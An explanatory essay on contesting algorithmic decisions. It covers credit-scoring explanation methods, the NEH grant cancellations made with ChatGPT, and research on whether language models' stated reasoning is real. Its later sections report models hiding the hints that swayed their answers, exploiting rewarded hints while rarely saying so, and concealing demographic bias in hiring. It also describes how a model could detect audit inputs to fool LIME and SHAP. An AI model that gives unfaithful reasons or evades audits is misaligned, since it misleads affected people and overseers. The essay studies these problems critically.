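The assistant in the default judgment experiment quoted passages from the court file, so a reviewer could read the evidence and see whether the company had met a requirement. The methods researchers usually apply to scoring models instead describe how the model responds to its inputs. A person who suspects she was wrongly refused has to work out from this description whether she is right.

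### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose a lender's model has two inputs: whether an applicant missed a loan payment in the past year, and what share of her income goes toward debts. (The numbers here are invented.) The model estimates the chance that she will repay, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 0.50. One applicant has a missed payment on file and spends 40 percent of her income on debts. She scores 0.44.

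Feature attribution divides the responsibility for a score among the inputs. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) names LIME and SHAP as the two explanation methods that credit-scoring researchers mostly study. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) takes four steps:

1. It makes up many applicants who differ slightly from the real one.
2. It runs the model on all of them.
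3. It fits a simple weighted sum to their scores.
4. It reports the weights.

Here LIME might estimate that, for people like her, a missed payment lowers the score by 0.11 and each extra percentage point of debt lowers it by about 0.007.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the average score of all applicants and splits the gap between that average and her score. To do this, it keeps some of her facts and fills in the rest from other applicants:

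| Facts kept from her application | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Missed payment | 0.50 |
| Debts | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.44 |

The missed payment lowers the average by 0.12 when SHAP adds it first (from 0.62 to 0.50) and by 0.14 when SHAP adds it second (from 0.58 to 0.44). SHAP takes the mean, 0.13, as the missed payment's share. The debts get 0.05, and the two shares add up to the whole gap of 0.18.

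Software produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for a small change that would reverse the decision. It might report that a rejected applicant would have got the loan if her debts had taken up 31 percent of her income. She would also have got it if she hadn't missed a payment, so whoever sets up the software has to decide which change it reports.

An anchor is an if-then rule that almost always predicts the model's decision when its conditions are met. The software tests rules on made-up applicants and keeps a short one that rarely fails, such as "if there is a missed payment and debts exceed 35 percent of income, refuse." If the model refuses 97 percent of the made-up applicants who meet both conditions, the anchor has a precision of 97 percent.

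Now suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. All of these explanations describe the model accurately, but the refusal is still a mistake. The explanation software can't detect the mistake because it works from the same file as the model.

### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish three decisions about the same person:

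- The normatively correct decision follows the fact that the lender really cares about. It approves her if she would repay and refuses her if she wouldn't.
- The epistemically correct decision follows the true probability that someone with her real circumstances would repay. It approves her if that probability is above the lender's threshold.
- The actual decision follows the lender's model and the data in the lender's file.

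When someone applies for a loan, nobody can observe whether she will repay it, and the lender can only estimate the true probability. By setting a threshold, the lender accepts that it will refuse some people who would have repaid. Both standards of correctness are based on the lender's own aims. Someone might also object that the threshold is unfair or that the model discriminates, but Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set those objections aside.

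They then rank what a person might be able to show, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What it means | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given her real circumstances and the lender's threshold | Wrong input values, or disagreement among equally good models |
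| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for someone similar | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound intuition |

### An error somewhere nearby

The argument for using explanations to contest decisions is that people can check them against common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this with a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. Their model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Both results look absurd, since asking for more money shouldn't improve anyone's chances.

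Suppose a model refuses an applicant's loan but approves a nearly identical application for a larger one. If both applications deserve the same answer, one decision was wrong, but the explanation can't show which. Perhaps the model should have approved her loan, or perhaps it should have refused the larger one too, in which case her refusal was correct.

A small artificial example, adapted from theirs, makes the gap clearer. The threshold is again 0.50:

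| Person | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| D | 0.65 | 0.70 | Approve | Approve |

A could complain that the model approved B, whose case is almost the same. The model did make a mistake, but the mistake was approving B. For people like C and D, LIME would show that the model's estimate falls as the true chance rises, when it should rise too. Yet the model decides both cases correctly. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one near a person's case does little to show that the decision about her was wrong.

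Intuitions can also be wrong. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may have nearly identical records, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan contract.

The argument is less convincing for anchors. Suppose the applicant answers the lender's rule with one of her own, that large savings are enough for approval. If her rule is correct and she has large savings, the refusal was wrong in her own case, not just in similar ones. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample for anchors involves someone the competing rule doesn't cover. However, it is the applicant's own rule that shows the refusal was wrong, and the anchor only identified the rule she was arguing against.

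The model in the German example was also poor. It was a decision tree that the researchers had allowed to grow without limit, and it was right 68 percent of the time. Approving everyone would have been right about 70 percent of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers were good risks. Ordinary testing would have revealed the model's poor accuracy before any applicant saw an explanation.

### Evidence that does justify a reversal

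Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can be enough to overturn a decision. The simplest is a wrong input value. Once the applicant proves that the missed payment isn't hers, the lender can rerun the model without it, and her score rises to about 0.55. The lender could object only by doubting the model it relies on. To make this challenge, she has to see her data and learn how the model scores the corrected version, which is one argument for letting people test a system with altered inputs.

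Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so a lender could easily have ended up with a different model that was just as accurate. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 0.5, and three such models give an applicant 0.48, 0.53 and 0.55. The lender happens to use the first and refuses her, though the other two would have approved her.

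If she should get the loan, one of the three models is wrong. If she shouldn't, two are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random from the three has at least a one-in-three chance of deciding her case wrongly:

min(1/3 refuse, 2/3 approve) = 1/3

The calculation assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. Three models are also too few for a reliable estimate. The lender should draw a larger set at random before looking at her case, so that it can't pick models that agree with its decision. Training many models to the same standards could be expensive.

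The one-in-three figure describes the lender's way of choosing a model, before anyone knows which one it will use, and not the chance that this refusal was wrong. If she really is a bad risk, the model that gave her 0.48 was right. The models' disagreement shows that her result depended partly on luck, which seems a good reason for a person to reconsider the case but a weaker one for reversing the decision automatically. All three models could also agree on a wrong decision, because they would all make the same mistake about a namesake's missed payment.

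The third kind is overruling evidence, meaning facts the model never considered that would change the answer. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce her drafts and the document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more facts doesn't increase wrong decisions on average, provided the predictions are the best possible from the facts available. But a lender usually has no model that includes the new facts, so the person contesting the decision has to argue how much they should count. The man whose €300,000 in readily available money didn't count toward his SCHUFA rating was in this position.

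This framework works best when the lender wants to get the decision right. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides' interests often conflict, but leave open who would then provide the evidence.

### What an explanation rules out

A model's explanations might still reveal how it behaves in general. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) investigates when this is possible. It starts from all the models a lender might be using. An applicant's score rules out every model that would have scored her differently, and an explanation may rule out more. The explanation is defined as informative if the remaining models could treat a random sample of other applicants in fewer ways.

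Their results for decision trees depend on whether the applicant knows a limit on the tree's depth, which is the number of questions it can ask in a row:

| Explanation | No limit on depth | Known limit on depth |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Uninformative | Informative |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | Uninformative | Informative |
| Anchor with 100% precision | Informative | Informative |
| Counterfactual from an approximate search | Uninformative | Informative |
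| Closest possible counterfactual | Informative | Informative |

A complex enough model can fit an explanation through a small irregularity near the applicant's case and behave in any way elsewhere. A model that would approve her with debts at 31 percent of her income might still refuse her at 30 percent. Collecting explanations from many applicants doesn't solve the problem. The closest possible counterfactual is an exception, because any smaller change would have left the decision the same, but the search methods used in practice aren't guaranteed to find it.

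These proofs cover data in tables, not text or images, and concern what an applicant can conclude with certainty, which is a demanding standard. A SHAP explanation might make some conclusions about a real lender's model more likely, a possibility Günther and colleagues leave for later work. They also stress that an informative explanation isn't necessarily useful.

A formally uninformative explanation can still help someone contest a decision. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. This is formally uninformative because it gives the model's answer for one precise set of facts, which a random sample of other people will almost certainly not include. But those are the facts in her correct file, so the model's answer for them is the one she needs.

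The difficulty is getting the lender to report that change rather than another. Huang and Grote point out that checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. For example, a woman who isn't white might have got an interview only if she had been both white and a man. Three traits that an employer must not consider give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. When changing one of these combinations changes the result, the explanation can be strong evidence by itself, as it was for Kenji. Freiesleben and colleagues' conclusions concern factual errors, so they don't apply to such cases.

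### Methods that disagree

In the loan example, LIME and SHAP at least agreed about which way each input pushed the score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had seen them disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the denial according to one explanation but favored approval according to another. In 86 percent of the responses to a separate online study of 24 data scientists, participants either used an arbitrary rule to resolve the disagreement, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know how to resolve it.

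When explanations disagree, it is hard to choose the most faithful one because tests of faithfulness disagree too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the facts that the explanation names and checks whether the model still supports the same answer. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those facts and checks whether that support drops.

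A model might refuse anyone with a missed payment or high debts, and an applicant might have both. The explanation "missed payment" would pass a test of whether the stated reason is enough for a refusal. It would fail a test of whether removing that reason would change the decision, because the model would still refuse her over the debts. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation has to justify the choice of test. When they examined a US bank's proposed method for selecting the reasons in refusal letters, they found that the legal setting supported some of the method's choices but did not settle others.

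A lender could try several explanation methods and send the applicant whichever explanation is hardest to dispute. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) warns that someone who explains a decision only once may have no incentive to tell the truth, and that a false explanation could make the decision impossible to contest.

A dishonest lender could hide its use of a forbidden factor from LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on made-up applicants, some of whom couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience. The lender could design a model that detects these applicants and scores them without the forbidden factor, while still using it on real applicants. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that both methods are vulnerable to this kind of deception.

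An honest lender can also get inconsistent explanations. LIME's explanations vary from one run to the next because it changes the inputs at random. Research cited in *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) found that in credit scoring, explanations from both methods become less stable as the imbalance between good and bad borrowers grows. Agreement between methods isn't much reassurance, because developers can train a model to produce it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes.

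### A ranking for the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods on how well they fit the Act. They rated each property of a method from 1 to 5, starting from estimates by ChatGPT that they then revised using the research literature. They combined the ratings according to how firmly they thought the Act required each property. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, their ratings and formula give these scores for the methods in the loan example:

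| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Counterfactuals (a method called DiCE) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the Act's rules on instructions to users and on technical documentation. Moderate changes to the legal weights didn't alter the rankings. Sovrano and colleagues caution that the scores only compare these methods with each other and don't prove that any complies with the law.

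The scores are even less useful for predicting whether an explanation will expose a mistake. SHAP gets the top score for faithfulness, and it would still deserve that score if it accurately reported the effect of a payment missed by someone else with the same name. Sovrano and colleagues also treat resistance to manipulation as only partly required under Article 86. That seems too lenient, since Article 86 is meant to help people who may be in a dispute with whoever writes the explanation.

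### Knowing where to look

Explanations can still help people decide where to look for errors. If a refusal letter mentions "payment history", for example, the applicant may check her credit file and find a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. Huang and Grote count this as support for contestation because they ask only whether the information justifies a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what justifies reversing the decision, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

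Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her what ratio would have got her approved, she can calculate that hers is already lower and conclude that the bank made an error. But the bank might instead report a different change that would have got her approved, and she would learn nothing about the error. Showing her the record is an easier and more reliable way to reveal it.

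In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. He can use the explanation to work out which part of his medical history to raise, provided he or an adviser knows enough medicine to see the connection.

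Simpler models avoid several of these problems, which strengthens Rudin's case for using them from the start. When a person can read the model itself, the lender can't pick whichever explanation method favors it. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model, whereas a structure they can inspect in advance gives them a specific step to dispute.

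The accuracy lost by using a simpler model may be acceptable. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes the advantage of large collections of decision trees over logistic regression in credit scoring as "material but not overwhelming." In the German data, a tree limited to three questions in a row was right 73 percent of the time, five percentage points more than the tree with no limit.

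Even a simple formula can leave out a decisive fact, and three short formulas could produce the scores 0.48, 0.53 and 0.55 as easily as three neural networks could. Idaho's budget formula was simple enough to print for each participant, but the participants' lawyers found the bad records behind it only when they investigated how the state had built it.

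## Is a language model's stated reasoning an explanation of its decision?

Idaho's formula produced a budget without reasons. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can produce a decision and a fluent paragraph defending it within seconds. People affected by its decisions are therefore less likely to complain that they got no reasons, and more likely to ask whether the reasons are the real ones. They can't tell from the paragraph alone, because the model writes its reasons as it writes everything else, by predicting one piece of text after another, and that process doesn't guarantee that the reasons describe what produced the decision.

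### The humanities grants

In early April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, canceled more than 1,400 research and education grants worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a federal judge in New York described the process. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) officials, wanted to cancel grants that conflicted with the new administration's priorities. NEH staff had already rated the grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). To find more, Fox gave ChatGPT short project descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to be under 120 characters and begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by an explanation. He submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to a list of exhibits published by ACLS, one of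 the scholarly associations that sued.

One project was a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT answered yes, explained that the industry had influenced local officials, and added "#DEI." Fox hadn't defined DEI and didn't know what the term meant in ChatGPT's answer.

The grantees saw none of this. The letters they received cited new funding priorities, the president's agenda and a failure to comply with the grant's terms. DOGE staff had sent the letters under the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed how anyone had chosen the grants. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. The plaintiffs also questioned the officials under oath.

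ChatGPT's answers helped put grants on the list, but a "no" did little to protect a grant. McDonald asked DOGE to spare projects whose ChatGPT rationales made clear they had no DEI component, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived. A historian who had obtained her one-line rationale and refuted it would probably have lost her grant anyway. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate", which explains the cancellations better than most of the rationales do.

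In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. She answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument," as quoted in PBS's *Judge finds Trump’s DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The rationales were useful in court as evidence of how officials had sorted the grants, and nobody had to establish why ChatGPT connected plastics with diversity.

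McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what the officials wanted and supplied reasons to match. This is plausible, and someone could test it by resubmitting the descriptions with a definition of DEI and a neutral question. The prompt's format is also a problem because "Yes" or "No" came first, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer unless the model had reasoned beforehand in text that the spreadsheet didn't include.

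### Court rulings drafted with AI

Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out mistakes. One, Neals (2025), later wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix, without permission and without telling anyone. The other, Wingate (2025), wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law against DEI programs in public schools. Both judges said an early draft had gone out without the usual checks. The errors included misquoted state law, invented quotations and references to people who had nothing to do with the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

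The lawyers could find these errors without an account of the AI's reasoning, since anyone with the statute and the case file can check a quotation. But they would have struggled to learn where the errors came from. Both judges removed the faulty rulings from public view, and in his final opinion Neals mentioned only that the court had accidentally released a "preliminary draft." Wingate maintained that the mistakes did not affect his core legal reasoning or the result. Neals did not address that question in his letter, and neither judge released the AI's output, so outsiders can't determine how much it contributed.

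A judge in Cartagena, Colombia, left a better record when he ruled in January 2023 that a health insurer had to exempt an autistic child from therapy fees. He printed his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the judgment, including the answer that the law did exempt autistic children. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that he had not let ChatGPT decide the case, and so had not violated due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting it. The court also called for guidelines requiring judges to disclose their use of AI and verify its output.

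The printed exchange can't prove that the judge made up his mind first, since people don't always write down their reasons in the order they thought of them. But with the exchange in print, a reviewing court can make a simpler check by removing the ChatGPT passage and seeing whether the remaining law and facts still support the result.

### Testing whether the reasons are real

Many newer models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. Here the reasoning comes first, so it could at least influence the result. Researchers usually test whether it is faithful by planting a cue:

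1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint that favors a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether two models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so detailed reasoning was not a sign of honesty. When training rewarded the models for exploiting such hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

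Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models whose developers have released them for anyone to download. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. They also depended heavily on who was grading. One grader was another language model, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other method searched for telltale phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models:

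| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single model | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

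The professor hint has the second-lowest acknowledgment rate with one grader and the highest with the other. A model can mention the professor in its chain of thought, say it will solve the problem independently, and then reason its way to the professor's answer. A phrase search would count that as an acknowledgment, while a stricter grader might not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. A court therefore can't judge from a single percentage how far to trust a model's reasons.

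Young's comparison of the chain of thought with the final answer matters more for someone reading a notice. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An agency that pasted only the final answer into its notice could leave out an influence that the model had written down in its chain of thought.

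The test questions came from exams, and the hints were fairly blatant. In a case file, the influence might be a caseworker's irritated email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this, testing 15 downloadable models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The cues revealed someone's political or ethical leanings, either in the user's message or in material received through a tool, such as emails or notes. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those leanings.

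All 15 models recorded this less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less often when they had to infer the leaning than when the text stated it. The first gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues tested contested opinions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, so their results don't give a rate for welfare or credit decisions. But they suggest that a model's reasons are less complete when it works from a file, as it would in most AI-assisted rulings.

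Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions, using different reasoning each time. Models that produce a long chain of thought were more faithful, but not entirely.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job candidates, a decision that employers do delegate to software. They used real résumés and changed only the names or other signs of race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of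 its culture from its careers page, and in some versions told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these changes, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

The researchers found no references to race or gender in the models' justifications, either by searching them or by having another model read them. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes a longer chain of thought. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never acknowledged either. A white man rejected by this system could have received a specific, sensible-sounding explanation about his experience, even though the same résumé under another name would have got an interview.

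Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' internal calculations. At each step of processing, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists over texts that signaled one group and over texts that signaled the other. The difference between the averages gave a direction, u, associated with race or gender. They then moved every list to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

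v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the group averages along the direction were 2 and 6, for example, the edit would set everyone to 4 and leave the rest of the list unchanged. The bias fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting tested, and usually below 1. Two of the four edited models lost less than half a percentage point on a general knowledge test, but one lost 3.7.

The edit also provides some evidence about the cause of the bias. The models favored candidates affiliated with historically Black colleges even when the résumés had no names. An edit built from explicit signs of race in unrelated texts removed most of that gap, so race was probably a large part of the reason, rather than just the colleges' prestige or location. The direction could also capture traits that go along with race, though. Nothing in the chain of thought indicated this. The researchers discovered the bias by comparing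 decisions on matched résumés, and they needed access to the model's internals only to investigate and reduce it. An employer who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access.

A later study, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), largely confirmed the result but found a smaller effect. It used a language model to propose traits that might affect decisions, then varied each trait in the same résumés and in made-up loan and university applications. Across seven models, the hiring biases that the models' stated reasoning didn't mention were about 3 to 5 percentage points, again favoring women and Black candidates. In two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 called the applicant's debts too high in one and outweighed by good credit in the other.

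Not every model left demographics out of its reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned them, sometimes to call them irrelevant. Those mentions are useful to an auditor, but they don't prove that Grok's decisions were fair, because a trait can affect a decision even when the model mentions it. Arcuschin and colleagues also counted a bias as unmentioned if the model cited the trait in up to 30 percent of the decisions that flipped, a looser standard than the complete absence of mentions that Karvonen and Marks found. Changing a name can change more than the implied race or gender. The hiring task covered only software engineering, and neither study followed a real employer's decisions.

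A rejected candidate could use the same method by asking the employer to rerun her résumé under a different name. One changed answer wouldn't prove much, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the employer would need to run each version many times. If she got an interview in 40 of 100 runs under her own name and 70 of 100 under the other, that would be much better evidence of the name's effect than any explanation the model could write.

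### People rationalize too

People's stated reasons can also fail to explain their decisions, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a model. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. The judges in Skeem's sentencing experiment treated poor and affluent defendants differently when given the same risk information, and their written reasons might not have revealed this either.

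Researchers have detected bias in employers much as they detected it in the models. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did so without having to ask any employer for an explanation. In the early 2000s, they sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with white-sounding names got about 50 percent more calls than those with Black-sounding names.

People also give incomplete reasons for their decisions, so incomplete reasons alone don't justify rejecting a model, but this comparison is a poor reason to trust the reasons a model gives. One model can apply the same unmentioned preference for thousands of employers at once, and a candidate can't escape it by applying elsewhere if the other companies use the same model. A model also doesn't risk losing its job or facing a perjury charge for lying about its reasons, as a human recruiter does. But a model is easier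 to test in one respect, because investigators can give it the same defendant's case under another name with no memory of its first decision, which they can't do with a judge.

Courts have long known that officials can invent reasons, and the law doesn't depend on taking their word. It requires written reasons partly to give challengers something definite to dispute. US courts generally judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time and reject justifications its lawyers think of later. In a 2019 case about adding a citizenship question to the census, the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason and insisted on "genuine justifications for important decisions." McMahon relied on that case to explain why the government had to hand over the records behind the grant cancellations.

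Written reasons lose some of their value when a model writes them. A requirement to give reasons can make an official think, and an empty or careless statement can reveal that she didn't. With a language model, she can produce equally polished reasons for either result in seconds. Readers can still check whether the stated facts are true and whether they justify the decision under the law. But unless someone stores the prompt, the documents the model received, its full output and the time of the decision, nobody can tell whether the reasons came before the decision or after a complaint, and the rule against later justifications won't work.

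Appeals are easier to extend from human decisions to model decisions. A new decision-maker can look at the evidence and decide again without knowing what actually caused the first decision, whether a person or a model made it. This works only if she examines the evidence herself, because giving the same file to the same model may repeat the mistake.

Disclosure can be even more useful when a model made the decision than when a person did, because a challenger who has the stored prompt can have someone change one fact and run it again. Asking the model afterward to explain its decision does not replace this test. ChatGPT would simply write a new answer, whereas McDonald, questioned under oath, could describe what he had known and admit that some of the rationales made no sense. A rerun also requires the same version of the model, so an agency that uses a company's chatbot needs a contract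 that keeps that version available until the appeal deadline has passed.

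## Which decisions need which kind of explanation?

If an employer reruns a rejected candidate's résumé under another name, the result is evidence about the decision, even if nobody explains it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people need a right to such evidence because an explanation alone rarely lets anyone overturn a decision. Stewart draws on 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, including Loomis's sentence, Robodebt and the Idaho budgets.

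### Who wins

Stewart searched two legal databases, US regulators' enforcement records, and case lists from journalists, academics and advocacy groups. A dispute counted if an algorithm had played a material part in a decision against someone, and someone had challenged the decision in court, before a regulator or through another formal process.

Challengers had full access to evidence if they obtained the inputs, the outputs, and either the logic or comparable cases. They had partial access if they obtained only outputs or could infer a pattern from group data. A win meant a favorable judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Leaving out 48 disputes that were still going on, the results were:

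| Evidence access | Won | Lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Stewart also rated the organization's explanation. A high rating meant that the explanation named specific factors and gave numbers for them, such as weights or a cut-off.

| Explanation | Won with access | Won without access |
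|---|---|---|
| High | 34 of 36 (94%) | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 (92%) | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 (94%) | 0 of 4 |

People who had access won as often without any explanation as with a detailed one. The only win without access came in California, where officials reversed mass lockouts of unemployment claimants in 2021 after a public outcry.

### Problems with the count

The first table has 11 resolved cases without access, and the second has 13. Counting the entries in Stewart's own case list gives 94 wins out of 101 with access and 1 out of 14 without. The success rates barely change, so these discrepancies can't explain the gap between cases with and without access, but they suggest that the coding was unsettled. For example, the text describes disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as losses despite access, while the list records all three as having no access.

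Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and matched the first result 88 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the question. This measures Stewart's consistency but not whether a second person would agree, and one might well disagree about two well-known cases. Stewart coded the SyRI claimants as having full access, although the Dutch state refused to disclose the indicators or the model, and Loomis as having none, although he saw his answers and all three scores. Correcting these two would raise the success rate in cases without access from 9 to 18 percent.

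In some cases, such as those of the Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam and the Austrian phone customer, the challengers sued for access itself. The list records both access and a win for each. Such cases would make access and winning correlate even if access never helped anyone win anything else.

All six losses with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. According to Stewart, courts examined the platforms' algorithms in detail, and the plaintiffs lost because of Section 230, a US law that largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. But in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held under an anti-terrorism law that the complaint failed even if everything in it was true. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, decided the same day, it declined to rule on Section 230. The other four cases also appear to have been decided on the complaint alone, before the plaintiffs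 could demand internal records. Moving all six to the row without access would widen the gap to 98 percent with access against 6 percent without, and would remove most of Stewart's evidence that people can get full access and still lose.

The biggest difficulty is selection, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may both persuade a judge to order disclosure and go on to win. Also, 17 of the cases without access are unfinished. The success rate without access would be 64 percent if all 17 succeeded and 4 percent if they all failed.

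The finding about explanations is even weaker. Nearly everyone with access won, so a good explanation could hardly improve their odds. The comparison among those without access rests on just 13 people. If a detailed explanation gave someone without access a 40 percent chance of winning, a group of four such people would still all lose about 13 percent of the time. The study also leaves out people who, unlike Kyle Behm, never learned enough to bring a challenge.

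The other evidence does fit a more modest conclusion, that once a dispute is under way, an explanation the challenger can't check is a poor substitute for the records.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes letting people collect evidence without suing. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her own application and see the score, its margin of error and her ranking for each, but not the model's internals. The organization would have to use the version of the model that made the decision. If it had deleted that version, the presumption would be in her favor.

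In Stewart's invented example, an employer's software rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. She tries these changes one at a time:

| Change to the application | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| Graduation year 2011, not 1991 | 0.71 |
| "Michael Gordon," not "Maria Gonzalez" | 0.58 |
| Newer names for the technologies she has used | 0.69 |

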